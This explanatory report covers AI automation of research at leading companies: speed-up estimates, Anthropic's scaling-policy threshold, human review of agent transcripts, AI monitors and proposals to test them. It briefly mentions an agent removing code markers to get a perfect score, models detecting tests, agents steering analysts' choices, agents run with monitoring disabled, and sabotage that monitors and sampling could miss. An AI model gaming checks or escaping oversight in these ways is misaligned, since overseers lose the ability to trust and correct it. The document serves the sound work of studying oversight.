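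1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods, which make that power go further. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows as before, methods must improve by more than twice as fast. For example, if each used to supply half of all progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the gain in methods is the square root of the gain in labour. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labour.
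3. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra puts the gain needed today at roughly ten times.

Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, their average estimate was a twelvefold speed-up from Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

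The estimate of ten depends heavily on the second step, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of improvement would take 4.8 times the labour, not nine. Cotra also says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten. But the argument explains how researchers could feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Someone may program ten experiments in a day, but the experiments still have to wait for chips and may all fail.

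### Assistance and autonomous research

According to Brinsa, METR's account mainly describes AI helping people do research. One researcher described experiments that nobody used to run because programming a single idea could take up to two days. With AI's help, people now test many more ideas. In this example, a person has the idea, an agent writes the code, and a person presumably decides what the result means. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

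Whether AI assists researchers or does the research on its own affects how far progress can accelerate. As long as AI assists, every experiment takes some of a researcher's attention, and a company can only add attention by hiring. If agents chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, a company could add researchers by buying computing power. METR's estimate of the speed of progress can't show which arrangement a company has, since either could double the speed. Anthropic's automation index provides better evidence, and its result of 26% led by AI, with no fully autonomous category, is consistent with a company in which AI mostly assists.

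METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Davidson considers the finding evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power cancels out the benefit of extra AI labour, though such a shortage might still slow progress later.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Whether progress is slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast has practical consequences for Anthropic, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

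In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

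In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

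Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average pace over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. If those 19 months included a slow stretch, progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true acceleration is larger than METR's comparison suggests.

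A threshold of exactly two also requires more precision than the measurement can provide. When any estimate between 1.3 and 3 is plausible, a company can cross the threshold and still report in good faith for months that it is just below it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by acting on the upper end of the range, or by letting an outside evaluator decide when it has met the threshold.

### Other ways to measure the automation of research

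*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics beyond benchmark scores for companies and outside organisations to track, with government support. The metrics cover how far companies have automated research, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

One measure is the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to computing power and other equipment instead of salaries. If computing rises from 20% to 60% of a company's research spending, machines have probably taken over some of the work. OpenAI's November paper includes a measure of this kind, which compares the cost of agents with the cost of staff. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of agent time a day. Spending is easier to audit than Claude's ratings, but if the price of running a model halves, the capital share can fall even while AI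 does more of the work.

Another metric is how researchers divide their time. If they move from writing code to reviewing it, AI is assisting them. If they also spend less time choosing experiments and interpreting results, AI has started to take over research decisions, a change that can't be detected by counting code. OpenAI has begun to measure this too.

The proposal also includes incidents in which AI systems subvert the research or people's oversight of it. The agent that removed the markers from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code to get a perfect score would be a small example. The number of incidents found depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a count needs to come with a description of the monitoring. Otherwise, a company that checks every run could look worse than one that checks none.

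*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also asks whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A single rate of progress like METR's cannot show this, because AECI combines benchmarks of what models can do. Anthropic's figures on how it allocates computing power could help if they separate capabilities work from safety work, and if outsiders can check how the company distinguishes the two.

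## Does human approval show that people are in charge?

According to the public statements that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed, people at the leading AI companies still make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as whether to deploy a model. An approval proves that someone had the right to say no, but it is weaker evidence that they had much influence on the decision. A manager who signs forty proposals a day without time to read them has far less control than one who works out independently what to decide, but their approval records may look the same.

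### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in organisations run entirely by people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects from the company's divisions.

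Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate recommends a project to a boss, who can always refuse. Each of them may or may not find out what the possible projects are worth. A boss who finds out picks the best one. A boss who doesn't can only accept the recommendation or do nothing, since a blind choice could be much worse. Accepting is the sensible option if the two want roughly similar things. The boss's expected payoff is:

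*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − cost of learning

*E* is the probability that the boss learns what the projects are worth, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. *B* is the payoff from the boss's favourite project, and *α* is the share of that payoff the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose *E* is 10%, *e* is 90% and *α* is 0.8. The boss makes the choice 10% of the time and the subordinate 81% of the time. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead. The boss approves every project that goes ahead, but the subordinate chooses 89% of them.

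The boss in this example is behaving rationally. Refusing every proposal they had not investigated would cut their payoff, not counting the effort of learning, from about 0.75*B* to 0.1*B*. Raising *E* from 10% to 20% would add less than 0.03*B*, because the subordinate's choices are already nearly as good as the boss's own. The boss gains less by checking when the subordinate is more capable and trustworthy. People may therefore supervise AI agents less as the agents improve, even if nobody decides to give up control.

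Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or has to decide quickly. AI agents create both conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so every careful review visibly delays the work. They also quote Anthropic's warning, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

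The comparison with a human subordinate is limited because the boss in the model knows *α*, and the subordinate's favourite project is generally at least somewhat good for the boss. Nobody can measure *α* reliably for an AI agent, partly because AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Approving a proposal without understanding it is also much riskier if the proposal could be disastrous.

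### An experiment on analysts' judgment

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether experts keep real authority when they work with an agent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who professionally analyse cause and effect in data. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much an advice service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

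Participants had to make four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes some of them, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and which statistical method to use for comparing farms.

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. The study compared people whose agents favoured opposite options, and had no group that did the task without an agent.

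On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because a coin flip set the agent's preference and participants would have matched it about 50% of the time even if the agent had no influence. Suppose the agent's preference determines a share *f* of decisions, and people make the rest independently and agree with it half the time. Then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86, so *f* is 72%. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

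Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

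The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier decisions affected the estimate on which people based it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

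Participants mostly left the agent's influence out of their accounts. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and 52% saw the recommendation as more their own work than the agent's. But when explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This casts some doubt on studies that use transcripts to work out who made a decision. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, for instance, some of the users credited with planning decisions may have been stating a preference they had picked up from Claude earlier.

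One limit of the experiment is that the researchers told the agent to take sides, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. But ordinary agents also have preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If so, many analysts who believe they are working independently could make the same choices because they use the same model.

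The study also used only one task, with invented data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience. Herdagdelen and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, but only after 17 participants had started.

Both options in the experiment were always reasonable, so participants risked little by following the agent and made no mistake by doing so. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% as a reason to worry that people will rubber-stamp decisions such as whether to deploy a model. The experiment supports this worry only indirectly, because people might reject a clearly dangerous proposal far more often than they question a choice between two sound statistical methods.

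### How much agent activity people review

Another way to judge human control is to measure how much of the agents' activity people review. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. On its most-used internal platform, AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work and flag about 100,000 a week for potentially harmful behaviour. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 of them.

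| Stage | Transcripts per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' work on the platform | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by AI monitors | About 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Reviewed by a person | About 50 | 0.00005 to 0.0001% |

At Anthropic, people review one transcript in every one to two million, and one in every 2,000 that monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues estimated the total number of transcripts from figures in two Anthropic documents. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' runs go to a person for review.

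These low shares don't show that oversight is poor. They count only dedicated safety reviews, so they leave out engineers who check an agent's work by reading its code before merging it. The monitors also cover far more transcripts than people could read, and most transcripts presumably contain nothing that needs a person's attention. The share will fall further whenever a company runs more agents, even if its monitors and reviewers work as well as before.

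A small sample can also be enough for some purposes. If people checked 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and found no problems, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 had a problem. This would be true whether the total was three million or 100 million.

Sampling is much less useful for finding rare, serious acts. If ten transcripts out of 100 million contained sabotage, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's 50 transcripts come from the flagged ones rather than a random sample, so they reveal little about what the monitors missed.

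The quality of oversight therefore depends heavily on the monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they watch. OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents started work with monitoring disabled. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitors at both companies by planting bad behaviour in records of agents' work. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the people who review the flags. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists standards for human reviewers as future work.

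### Apollo Research's proposals

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed several measures that would be more informative than the share of transcripts reviewed. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop these measures into a reporting standard for AI companies.

The first method is to plant known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many get past both monitors and people. The US Transportation Security Administration already does this by projecting images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

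The result depends on what counts as catching a flaw. Pistillo and colleagues describe the measure as the share of flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 180, of which people act on 120, and people notice five of the other 20 without help. Only 15 flaws (7.5%) count as missed under that definition. But people left another 60 in a queue or wrongly dismissed them, so nobody acted on 75 of the 200 (37.5%). The second figure is the better measure of human control, especially at a company where people see one in every 2,000 flags.

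Companies would also report the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a repair. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Publishing only how quickly reviews start would have left out that last delay.

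Pistillo and colleagues warn that a burst of flags could overwhelm reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flags would take almost two years. This is a worst case, because a company could assign more people in an emergency, and Anthropic's software already filters out most flags before anyone sees them.

Under the remaining proposals, which concern decisions, companies would report the automation level of each type of research task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. Without this detail, a low company-wide average could hide one project that agents run from start to finish. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use on experiments without permission.

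Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down. The list would establish who has formal authority. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. To test whether people have real authority, companies would plant flawed proposals for these decisions and count how many of them people reject. They would also disclose every case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

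### Problems with the tests

Reviewers, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would therefore probably overstate how well reviewers detect flaws. Companies can reduce the problem by planting flaws rarely and without warning, but collecting enough results then takes longer. They also have to remove every planted flaw afterwards.

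A planted flaw can only be as subtle as its designer can make it. Reviewers who catch 95% of ordinary security holes may still miss sabotage by a model that can analyse the code better than they can. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that review fails than a high score is that it works.

The measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. Reviewers can shorten review times by dismissing flags without reading them properly. A manager can catch every flawed proposal by rejecting all proposals, so a company also needs to know how often its managers reject sound ones.

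People who reject every flawed proposal could still be influenced in the way that Herdagdelen and colleagues found. Both options in their experiment were sound, so participants had nothing to reject. An agent could similarly determine a company's research direction through a long series of reasonable suggestions. To detect this, a company could randomly vary which option its agents favour, as the experiment did. It could also have people write down their own choice before they see the agent's, much as KIberblick advises individual users to do.

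Apollo Research has an interest in these proposals, since it runs such tests and recommends that outside assessors examine companies' reports. But other evidence also supports using outside assessors. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

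### What laws and official proposals require

According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the state's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework for their most advanced models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These assessments are relevant because agents do AI research inside the companies, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them.

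New York law requires safety protocols, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues found that these and other existing or proposed rules mostly do not require companies to give specific information about how much research, review and decision-making they have handed to AI. A company could therefore publish a safety framework without revealing how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

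Several bills in the US Congress focus on emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require safety frameworks and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give such powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Officials could find it hard to use these powers well if they don't know which parts of a company's research depend on agents. A bill that Representative George Whitesides introduced in August is more directly relevant, since its stated aim is to monitor AI systems that improve themselves.

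California has gone further in its recommendations. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed later that month, and the Government Operations Agency delivered a report with expert advice in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of self-improving AI.

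The report also calls for transparency into automated AI research. Pistillo and colleagues say the agency recommended compulsory reporting similar to Anthropic's voluntary publication of automation levels. Of these official proposals, this comes closest to a duty to report autonomy, but it is not yet law. The measures in the governor's announcement do not include planting flaws to test human reviewers, timing their work, listing decisions reserved for people or counting rejected proposals. The independent testers could do some of this if the state's standards required them to examine a company's staff and procedures as well as its models.

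The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". If a law used those words to define what the state may cap, a company might argue that the cap did not apply because an employee approved each step. Regulators would then have to decide how much the employee must understand, and how often the employee must reject a step, for the approval to count as human input.
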